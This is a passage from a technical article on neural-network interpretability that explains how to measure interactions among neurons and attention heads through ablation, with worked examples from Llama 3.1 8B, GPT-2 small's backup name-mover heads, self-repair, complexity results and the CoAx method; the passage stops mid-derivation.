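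The ratio of joint damage to the sum of the single effects can be lower for three features than for two without any third-order interaction. Suppose each feature has a single effect of 1 and each pair has a joint effect of 1.48, or 0.74 of the sum. Every pairwise interaction is then −0.52. With no third-order term, removing all three features would do 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44 of damage, or 0.48 of the sum. There is a third-order interaction only if the measured damage differs from 1.44.

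### The choice of starting point

All these interactions are measured by removing neurons from the intact network. Restoring neurons to the fully ablated network can reveal effects that removal hides. In the example where any one of three neurons is enough, restoring one raises the score from 0 to 1.

Some research on masking parts of a model's input uses both starting points. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) splits a model's output into an AND part and an OR part. For the AND part, it applies the Möbius transform starting from a fully masked input. For the OR part, it reverses the roles of kept and masked variables. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) gives the formula for the OR interaction:

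$$I_{\text{or}}(T) = -\sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus L)$$

Here $v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus L)$ is the OR part of the output with the variables in $L$ masked. Replacing $v_{\text{or}}$ with $F$ gives $I(T)$, because $F(N \setminus L) = F(N) - D(L)$ and the constant $F(N)$ cancels out of the sum. The description is therefore simplest when it starts from the intact network for units that can replace one another, and from the fully ablated network for units that are all needed.

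Intermediate starting points are possible too. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, define the pairwise interaction for any background $A$ of neurons already removed:

$$I_A(i,j) = D(A \cup \{i,j\}) - D(A \cup \{i\}) - D(A \cup \{j\}) + D(A)$$

They studied a simulation of the fly nerve cord with 4,604 neurons. Earlier researchers had found that 148 of them were enough to produce a walking rhythm: 144 motor neurons, the neuron that receives the stimulus and three interneurons, which connect other neurons. With only these 148 working, the rhythm score fell by 0.017 on average. Also removing any one, any two or all three of the interneurons increased the loss to 0.912 in every case. This matches the pattern in the bottom row of the table, so the third-order interaction among the interneurons, with the neurons outside the 148 silenced, should be about +0.9.

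Yet Mahdavi and colleagues report a third-order term of only +0.058 and one dominant pair interaction of −0.89, and conclude that the circuit is close to pairwise. The likely explanation is a different background of working neurons. They found that a fourth interneuron can largely replace one of the three, reducing the loss from 0.912 to 0.078. With the fourth neuron working, only two of the original three remain essential, and the third-order interaction would fall to about 0.08. Its size would then depend on a neuron outside the three.

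### Averaging over backgrounds

One way to avoid choosing a background is to average over many. If each of the other neurons in a set $N$ is equally likely to be working or ablated, the average interaction is

$$\bar I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus T} 2^{-|R|}\, I(T \cup R)$$

For a pair among three neurons, the average pairwise interaction is the pairwise interaction plus half of the third-order one. If any one of the three neurons is enough, the average pairwise interaction is 0.5 instead of 0, and the average single effect is 0.25. Averaged single and pair terms can therefore include part of the higher-order interactions, but computing them this way still takes all eight runs.

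*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) shows how much the two definitions can differ in real proteins. In one example, changing a molecule that binds to a protein weakened the binding by 2.2 kcal/mol in the normal protein, but strengthened it by 1.5 kcal/mol when the protein carried a particular mutation. Averaged across all four versions of the protein, the change strengthened the binding by 0.4 kcal/mol.

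They also analysed four mutations in a potassium channel, measuring the energy needed to open its pore. Relative to the normal channel, the average size of the terms rose from 6.9 for single mutations to 7.9 for pairs, 11.1 for sets of three and 19.1 for all four together. Averaging over backgrounds left the four-way term at 19.1 but reduced the average size at each lower order to between 1.6 and 2.0. Much of what looked like single and pairwise effects in the normal channel came from the interaction of all four mutations.

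Poelwijk and colleagues consider averages more informative about a mutation's general effect. But they warn that most possible combinations of mutations would produce a protein that doesn't work, and that averaging over them would reveal little about real proteins. Similarly, a network with a random half of its neurons ablated may behave so differently from the intact one that interactions measured in it reveal little about how the trained network works.

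MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, average over realistic activations instead. They give the other variables random values drawn from data, and write the output on one input as the mean output plus a term for each variable, each pair and so on. For two independent variables with values $x_0$ and $y_0$ on the present input, the terms are

$$W(x_0) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_0,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X,Y)]$$

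$$W(x_0,y_0) = f(x_0,y_0) - \mathbb{E}[f(x_0,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X,y_0)] + \mathbb{E}[f(X,Y)]$$

The first term measures how much $x_0$ matters for an average $y$, whereas a single ablation measures how much it matters for the $y$ on the current input. If $f = xy$ and $y_0 = 0$, replacing $x_0$ doesn't change $f$ on this input, but $W(x_0)$ can still be large.

The next table applies each definition to the example of three neurons where any one is enough. In the last row, each neuron outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability across the data, independently of the others, so the mean score is 7/8.

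| Definition | Each single term | Each pair term | Third-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing from the intact network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring to the ablated network | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Removing, averaged over backgrounds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, when all three output 1 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

The rows for restoring and for MacLeod and colleagues measure contributions to the score instead of damage, so substitutes have negative pair terms in those rows. None of the rows is wrong, but a claim such as "these neurons have no pairwise interaction" is incomplete unless it states which definition of interaction it uses.

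MacLeod and colleagues also decompose the mean output over all inputs. For two variables, the interaction term is the mean output when both values come from the same input, minus the mean output when they come from separate inputs. They call this a generalised covariance. It is always zero for independent variables, even if the network feeds them into an AND gate, so it measures something different from ablation damage.

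In a blog post about the decomposition, MacLeod and colleagues argue that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. Their example is a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word won't change the answer, but the words obviously matter together. They suggest a check that takes little compute: ablate a whole set and compare the damage with the sum of the single effects. A difference proves that the set contains interactions but doesn't show which units they involve. Agreement could mean that the set has no interactions or that they cancel out.

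### Groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Ablating whole sets of neurons is useful only if the experimenter has good candidate sets. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for such sets without choosing a behaviour in advance. The researchers, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million aimed at particular behaviours.

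The search had three steps.

1. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's most likely next token, using the size of its activation times its gradient at the last token of the prompt. They kept the top five neurons in each layer.
2. They built a graph in which a link joins two neurons that appeared together in these lists unusually often. "Unusually" means at least eight standard deviations more often than the neurons' individual frequencies would predict.
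3. They used Leiden, an algorithm that divides a graph into tightly linked groups, to find what they call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts. They then tested the communities on about ten million new prompts. For a chosen subset of the layers that a community spans, they set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction. A community passed on a prompt if it met three conditions:

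- removing the community gave a KL divergence of at least 0.7, so it was necessary
- removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, also gave at least 0.7
- removing all of them except the community and the always-on neurons gave at most 0.2, so the community was sufficient within those layers

The condition on whole layers excludes cases where those layers contribute nothing to a prediction, because any group in them would then be trivially sufficient to preserve it.

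On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer. A single community passed for at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and for at least twelve on 3.3%. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, coverage was still 6.7%. Passing means that the community accounts for what the MLP neurons in the tested layers contribute at the last token. The community need not explain the whole prediction, because attention heads and all other layers remain active.

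Even badly chosen groups would pass on some prompts, because there are many communities and subsets of layers to try on each prompt. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. This gap is good evidence that the search finds real groups, but the baseline is high enough that a pass on one prompt is weak evidence about any particular community.

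The search uses only each neuron's individual influence and how often pairs appear together. It doesn't measure interactions, and two neurons can be influential on the same prompts without affecting each other. The method can also miss neurons like the three in the opening example, whose gradients are zero. Higher-order effects can show up only when the experimenters ablate whole communities.

### All 64 subsets of one group

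One community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", at 75% probability. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", at 33%.

Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. Removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and another four neurons that are always on, and removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing the six as well, so that only the four always-on neurons remained, gave 3.15, which is less than removing the six alone. So the other MLP neurons in those layers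 probably push some predictions in the wrong direction when the six are gone.

They then took 100 prompts on which the group passed the tests and removed every subset of the six neurons in turn. They kept the always-on neurons working and all the other MLP neurons in the six layers ablated throughout. The table shows the mean KL divergence for the most damaging subset at each reported number of removals.

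| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The most damaging two (in layers 5 and 14) | 0.65 |
| The most damaging three (in layers 5, 12 and 14) | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own. The divergence is 0.68 when it is the only member left, compared with 4.56 when none are left. Yet removing it from the full group barely changes the divergence. Even with only the neurons in layers 5 and 12 left, the divergence falls to about 0.2. A sweep of single removals would therefore rank the strongest member as nearly irrelevant.

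These figures are enough to put a lower bound on a third-order interaction. Damage here is the increase in KL divergence over the 0.06 with all six present. In terms of the divergences $K$ themselves, the interaction is

$$I(5,12,14) = K(5,12,14) - K(5,12) - K(5,14) - K(12,14) + K(5) + K(12) + K(14) - K(\varnothing)$$

where the numbers stand for the neurons in those layers. No pair has a divergence above 0.65, and no single removal has one below 0.06. The interaction is therefore at least

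$$2.20 - 3 \times 0.65 + 3 \times 0.06 - 0.06 = 0.37$$

Rounding in the published figures could change this by a few hundredths. The real value is probably larger, because the calculation uses the worst pair's damage for all three pairs. If the other two pairs did no damage, the value would be about 1.6. Either way, an experimenter with perfect data on all single and pairwise removals would underestimate the damage from removing these three neurons.

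Shilov and colleagues describe the group as a form of "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. As with pairs, KL divergence can show a third-order interaction even when the neurons' contributions to the log-odds add up. Suppose the log-odds of a vowel-initial word are 6, and three neurons each contribute 3.

| Neurons removed | Log-odds | Probability of a vowel | KL divergence |
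|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.68 |
| 3 | −3 | 5% | 3.02 |

The log-odds have no interaction, but on the KL scale the third-order interaction is about 1.1, and the divergences look much like the measured ones. So the bound of 0.37 shows that pairs can't predict the KL divergence, but it doesn't show that the network combines the three neurons in any special way. Repeating the 64 runs and measuring the difference in logits between vowel-initial and consonant-initial words would help to tell whether the interaction comes from the network or from the KL scale.

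About 86,000 other MLP neurons were already ablated, so 0.37 does not bound the third-order interaction in the intact model. There, some of those neurons might partly compensate for three missing members, which would reduce the damage. They evidently can't fully compensate for all six, since removing the whole group from the otherwise intact model did a lot of damage.

The prompts were all ones on which the group had passed the tests. This selection partly explains why the divergence is low with all six present and high with none. It affects the values for one, two and three removals less, because the tests didn't involve removing part of the group. Still, the averages leave out prompts such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the common phrase without the group.

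In other communities, removing one neuron has a larger effect. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from "Delta.exe". In the same kind of experiment, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single ablation is enough to find that neuron, but not to show what the other six do. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may be chains in which neurons perform successive steps, while others may repeatedly strengthen the same signal. They also tested every subset of two nine-neuron communities, which took 512 combinations for each because every extra neuron doubles the number.

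## Why can larger groups not all be tested?

Testing every subset of the six "an" neurons took only 64 ablations, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the size of the network. Among $n$ units, the number of groups of size $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}{k!}$$

and there are $2^n$ subsets of all sizes. The table converts these counts into time, assuming 100 prompts per subset and 1,000 forward passes a second, which is ten subsets a second.

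| Units | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons | 120 (12 seconds) | 560 (56 seconds) | 1,820 (3 minutes) | 65,536 (1.8 hours) |
| GPT-2 small, 144 heads | 10,296 (17 minutes) | 487,344 (14 hours) | 17 million (20 days) | 2 × 10⁴³ (7 × 10³⁴ years) |
| GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons | 6.8 × 10⁸ (2 years) | 8.3 × 10¹² (26,000 years) | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ (240 million years) | over 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ |
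| Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 MLP neurons | 1.05 × 10¹¹ (330 years) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (51 million years) | 1.8 × 10²¹ (6 trillion years) | over 10¹³⁸⁰⁰⁰ |

With ten thousand machines running at this speed, testing every pair of neurons in Llama would take 12 days, but testing every triple would take about 5,000 years. Gradients have a similar limit. Estimating every pair takes one extra pass per neuron, but triples require third derivatives, which take one extra pass per pair. Estimating every triple therefore takes roughly as long as ablating every pair.

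Even with unlimited compute, the results would be hard to interpret. If no neurons interacted and the measurements contained only normally distributed noise, about 60,000 of Llama's pairs and about 9 billion of its triples would still show an interaction more than five standard errors from zero. The experimenter would have to raise this threshold, which would hide the weaker real interactions, or use more prompts.

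### Testing every subset of a shortlist

A common compromise is to choose a few neurons and test all their subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets, so testing them all on one prompt takes about four seconds at the speed assumed above.

One of the questions was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and to reach it a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz overwrote neurons with their activations on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and counted a success when the model came to prefer "Simba" to "Scar". (This isn't strictly an ablation, because the replacement values carry information about the simpler question.)

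Overwriting all 12 neurons switched the answer, but so did overwriting as few as 4 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. Yavuz tried every subset, so it is certain that no three of the 12 Qwen neurons would have switched the answer. A search that tries only some subsets can find a small group that works, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

Across the three models and 20 questions of this kind, Yavuz found 28 cases in which overwriting the full group switched the answer. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it. So even if a group switches the answer only when all its neurons are overwritten, a different group may also be able to switch it.

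All of this applies only to the 12 neurons on the shortlist. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, which can form about 5 × 10⁵² groups of 12, and Yavuz tested one group per question. Each group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured single effects and the next six by gradient estimate. The second six were meant to include neurons with weak individual effects, but a gradient also estimates a single neuron's effect. Yavuz acknowledges that this selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs within these groups departed from additivity by more than the chosen threshold, but because of how the neurons were selected, this is not strong evidence against interactions in general.

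Researchers can also choose groups using what they know about the subject. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* took its eight sets of three features from biological processes such as cell division and metabolism. Choosing groups this way finds interactions only where someone already expected them. Despite the paper's title, its coverage of triples is not exhaustive.

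### When can single effects be used as a filter?

One shortcut is to ablate each neuron on its own, keep the 100 with the largest effects, and test combinations of only those. At the speed in the table, testing all 4,950 pairs would take 8 minutes, and testing all 161,700 triples would take 4.5 hours.

This is valid only if interactions occur where lower-order effects do, an assumption statisticians call heredity. In its strong form, two units can interact only if each has an effect on its own, and three can interact only if all their pairs do. In its weak form, one such lower-order effect is enough. Testing pairs under the weak form means combining each of the 100 neurons with every other neuron in the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 46 million pairs, which would take 53 days to test.

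In the toy network, neurons 1 and 2 interact, although removing neuron 2 alone has no effect. Strong heredity would therefore exclude this pair, while weak heredity would keep it. Neither form works for the three neurons that can all replace one another, because a filter on single effects or pairs discards the group before anyone removes all three.

Heredity is often a reasonable assumption in other experiments. If temperature and pressure interact in a chemical process, it would take a coincidence for each to have exactly no effect of its own. But removing a single redundant neuron can have no visible effect simply because other neurons make up for its loss. The filter is therefore most likely to miss the groups that researchers need joint ablations to find.

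One could also filter in reverse, by ablating all the neurons and restoring each one on its own. This finds the three substitutes but misses neurons that are all needed together, because restoring one has no effect while the others are missing.

### Parity, where smaller groups give no hint

Running both filters isn't enough either. Suppose a network has to report whether four random bits contain an odd number of ones. This task, called parity, extends XOR to more than two inputs. As with XOR, knowing only some of the bits gives no information about the answer.

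If one neuron carries each bit, removing any one of the four neurons lowers accuracy to 50%, and the ordinary sweep finds them all. Now suppose four neurons carry identical copies of each bit, so the group has 16 neurons, and the later layers read a bit as 1 if any of its copies outputs 1.

- Starting from the intact network, removing any three neurons does nothing, because every bit still has at least one copy.
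- Starting with all 16 ablated, restoring any three does nothing, because at least one bit is still missing.
- No neuron's activation is correlated with the right answer, so correlations with the answer don't help either.

Of the 1,820 groups of four neurons, only four do any damage when removed, one for each bit. Finding them among 16 neurons takes three minutes. If the same 16 were hidden among Llama's 458,752 neurons, an experimenter testing groups of four at random would need about 5 × 10²⁰ tries on average to find the first.

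This example is contrived, and the copies would be easy to notice because their activations match perfectly. But a search that adds one neuron at a time to a group has the same weakness without copies. *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions* (2015) describes this weakness in the analysis of brain recordings, where the aim is to find which earlier signals predict a later one. Adding the most informative signal at each step misses signals that are informative only together. Testing all subsets would find them, but according to the paper, this is feasible only for small subsets.

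### What complexity theory proves

Particular search strategies fail on these examples, but a better algorithm might still exist, especially one that can read the weights as well as run ablations. A large number of subsets doesn't by itself make a problem hard. If damages added, the ten most damaging neurons to remove together would be the ten with the largest single effects, no matter how many groups of ten there were.

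Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a fast algorithm is possible, given full access to the network's weights. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons without attention. Hidden neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, and the final output is either 0 or 1. The table lists the results for behaviour on given inputs.

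| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation: can removing at most $k$ neurons change the answer? | NP-complete |
| Clamping: can fixing at most $k$ neurons at a given value change the answer? | NP-complete |
| Patching: can giving at most $k$ neurons their activations from another input produce that input's answer? | NP-complete |
| Robustness: does the answer survive the removal of any $k$ or fewer neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete |

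A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast way to find solutions would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. For a coNP-complete problem, counterexamples, rather than solutions, are quick to check. A single ablation can show that a group isn't robust, but in general there is no comparably short proof that it is.

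Adolfi and colleagues prove that the ablation query is hard by translating another hard problem into it, the clique problem. Given a list of which people know each other, the task is to find $k$ people who all know one another. One can make the translation with a network like this:

1. Give each person a neuron that outputs 1.
2. Give each pair of acquaintances a neuron that outputs 1 only if both people's neurons are ablated.
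3. Make the final output change from 0 to 1 when at least $k(k-1)/2$ of the pair neurons are active.

There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs among $k$ people, so removing $k$ neurons changes the answer only if they represent $k$ people who all know one another. An algorithm that could quickly find such a group in any network could therefore quickly solve the clique problem. Removing fewer than $k$ neurons never changes the answer, so ablating smaller groups doesn't help find the right $k$. For $k = 10$, the answer changes only when 45 pairs are active, and nine people form at most 36.

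This worst-case result means that, if the standard belief is right, no algorithm can answer these queries quickly for every possible network. Networks trained on text may be much easier than networks built to encode lists of acquaintances, and the proof doesn't show how often training produces hard cases. The result also concerns how the time grows with network size, so it doesn't rule out brute force on a network of 16 neurons. The proofs are for perceptrons, but transformers contain perceptrons, so they seem unlikely to be easier in the worst case.

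Less ambitious queries can be easy to answer. Suppose a network gives the right answer when intact and the wrong one with everything ablated. If an experimenter lists the neurons in any order and ablates them from the front, at some point ablating one more neuron must change the answer from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 19 steps for Llama's 458,752 neurons. The neurons still working just before that point are sufficient for the right answer, and at least one of them is indispensable to that set. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set quasi-minimal. It may be far larger than the smallest sufficient set, which is hard to find.

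The theory leaves open the possibility of searching trained networks quickly, but only with some assumption about the network, such as heredity or a limit on the size of interactions. If the assumption is false for a particular model, the search may miss a group without any sign of it.

### A network small enough to test completely

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained networks that serve as test cases for interpretability. One network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. All 65,536 subsets of its neurons could easily be tested, but ARC's researchers say they have not fully understood the network despite substantial effort.

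The network is recurrent, meaning that its neurons compute their new values from the next number and their own previous values. ARC found what some of them do by reading the weights. After a rescaling that doesn't change the network's behaviour, neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. When the next number is $x$, their new values are approximately

$$h_2' = \max(0,\; h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4' = \max(0,\; x - h_2 - h_4)$$

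The values of neurons 2 and 4, $h_2$ and $h_4$, add up to the largest number so far, $m$, which starts at 0. When the next number $x$ is read, neuron 2 takes the value $m$, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which $x$ exceeds $m$, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is then the larger of $m$ and $x$, which is the new maximum. On the numbers 1, 3, 2, the pair $(h_2, h_4)$ goes through (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), with sums of 1, 3 and 3.

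Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 outputs how far the newest number falls below the running maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. The researchers also didn't work out how much error their approximations introduce. Their standard is unusually strict, because it requires an explanation that lets one calculate the network's accuracy at least as efficiently as running the network on random examples. Someone with a looser standard might say that five of the 16 neurons are well understood. By ARC's own standard, the largest network in the collection that its researchers more or less fully understand has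 32 weights.

A complete set of ablations would show how neurons 2 and 4 depend on each other. If neuron 4 outputs zero throughout, neuron 2 has nothing to add and stays at its starting value of 0. Removing neuron 2 as well then makes no difference, so $D(2,4) = D(4)$ and $I(2,4) = -D(2)$, apart from small approximation errors. An experimenter could infer from this that neuron 2 probably does nothing without neuron 4. But the same relations would hold if neuron 4 were feeding neuron 2 a running total or a count, so the experimenter would still have to find out that the two neurons compute a maximum.

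## How can a backup be found when it does nothing in the intact network?

GPT-2 small can still name the right person after losing the three attention heads that contribute most to the name task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, zeroing all three heads lowered the average logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Other heads make up for most of the loss, and few of them look important until those three are removed.

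The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 heads that work in three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. At the last word, other heads use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name-mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The steering signal carries both the repeated name and its position, and the position has more than twice the effect.

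Wang and colleagues found the backups by accident. Each type of head in the circuit had several copies, so they knocked out all three name-movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. (They used mean ablation and started from a difference of 3.56, so this isn't comparable with the drop of 0.28.) They then measured the direct effect of every other head, meaning what its output contributes to the logits without passing through other heads. Eight heads had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group. They called these "backup name-movers".

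Wang and colleagues call this cut-off arbitrary. Four of the eight heads behave much like the name-movers, and the other four attend partly or mainly to the wrong name.

| Heads zeroed | Single effects added | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. The damage within each group is slightly sub-additive, so the excess must come from interactions between the groups. If each group counts as one unit, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

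### What makes up for the loss?

The direct contributions to the logit difference show where the compensation comes from.

| Heads | Intact model | Primaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight documented backups add 1.11 and the other heads add 1.17, so the backups provide only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from the two heads that lower the right name's score. Wang and colleagues found that both became less negative after the knockout, and one began to raise the score.

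In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They expected the damage to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. The damage was smaller than that for most prompts and layers.

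In one example of the Hydra effect, named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that supported the prediction was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

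Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards it for coping with damage. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, and they consider the guess disproved. However, dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that isn't lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but very unevenly. The same head could have almost no repair on one token and more repair than loss on another.

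Some of the repair involves no backup at all. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP block could have responded. The cause is LayerNorm, a normalisation step that divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter and the divisor smaller. If the right token's logit was $L$, the head's direct effect was $d$ and the new divisor is $S'$, then the new logit is

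$$L' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(L - d)$$

assuming the replacement value contributes nothing to that logit. Suppose $L = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. The rescaling matters less for a logit difference, which is usually much smaller than a single logit. A 2% increase adds only 0.05 to a difference of 2.57.

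Rushing and Nanda also traced some repair to individual neurons that partly erase a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In one layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

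An erasing neuron can easily look like a backup. In the example, removing the head does 0.3 of damage, removing the neuron does −0.7, and removing both does 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7, which is super-additive even though the neuron can't do any of the head's work. A positive interaction is therefore not enough to identify a backup.

Some evidence also suggests that the backup name-movers are ordinary name-movers that usually have nothing to add because earlier heads have already copied the name. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the primary heads receive, the backups began copying names. They also copy names in other kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads refine a running prediction of the next token, so a later head can make any improvement that an earlier one didn't. But they note that some basic types of head don't seem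 to have substitutes.

### Two units that look identical

The difficulty in finding a backup is clearest when the backup does nothing at all in the intact network. Suppose a network has a primary unit, a backup and an irrelevant unit. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary unit works and 0 after its removal, and let $b$ be the backup's activation. The score is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

The backup and the irrelevant unit both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The irrelevant unit doesn't appear in the formula.

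| Measurement | Backup | Irrelevant unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Further damage from removing it after the primary | 1 | 0 |

Any ranking that uses only the first three rows must give the two units the same score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a construction like this to prove its first proposition. The proof covers only measurements of one unit at a time in the intact network, so it may still be possible to recognise a backup from its weights, what it attends to, or how its activity varies with that of the primary unit.

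### Measuring each candidate twice

CoAx, the method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, adds the measurement in the last row. The experimenter supplies a primary set $S$ (unrelated to the LayerNorm divisor), and every other unit is a candidate backup.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
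4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the further change.
5. Rank the candidates by how much larger the change is in step 4 than in step 2.

For a candidate $u$, let $\delta_u$ be the list of logit changes in step 2 and $\delta_{u|S}$ the list in step 4. The size of a list of changes $v$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

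where $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$. This is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. It ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, and it gives more weight to tokens the model considers likely. The score is $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so the experimenter doesn't need labelled prompts.

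An erasing neuron gets a low score because its effect shrinks when the head it responds to is removed. However, the score ignores the direction of an effect, so a unit that becomes more harmful after the removal can rank as highly as one that becomes more useful, and a unit whose effect reverses but stays the same size scores 0.

Scoring takes two shared runs plus two for each candidate, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 heads outside the primary set, which require 284 runs over the prompts. With 48 prompts, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

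### A sum of interactions

The paper's second proposition explains how the change in a unit's effect relates to the interactions defined earlier. The damage from removing $S$ and $u$ together is the sum of the interactions $I(T)$ over every nonempty group $T$ of those units. The damage from removing only $S$ is the same sum over groups that don't contain $u$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the groups that do contain $u$, and one of these is $u$ by itself, whose term is the single effect $D(u)$. Subtracting that too gives

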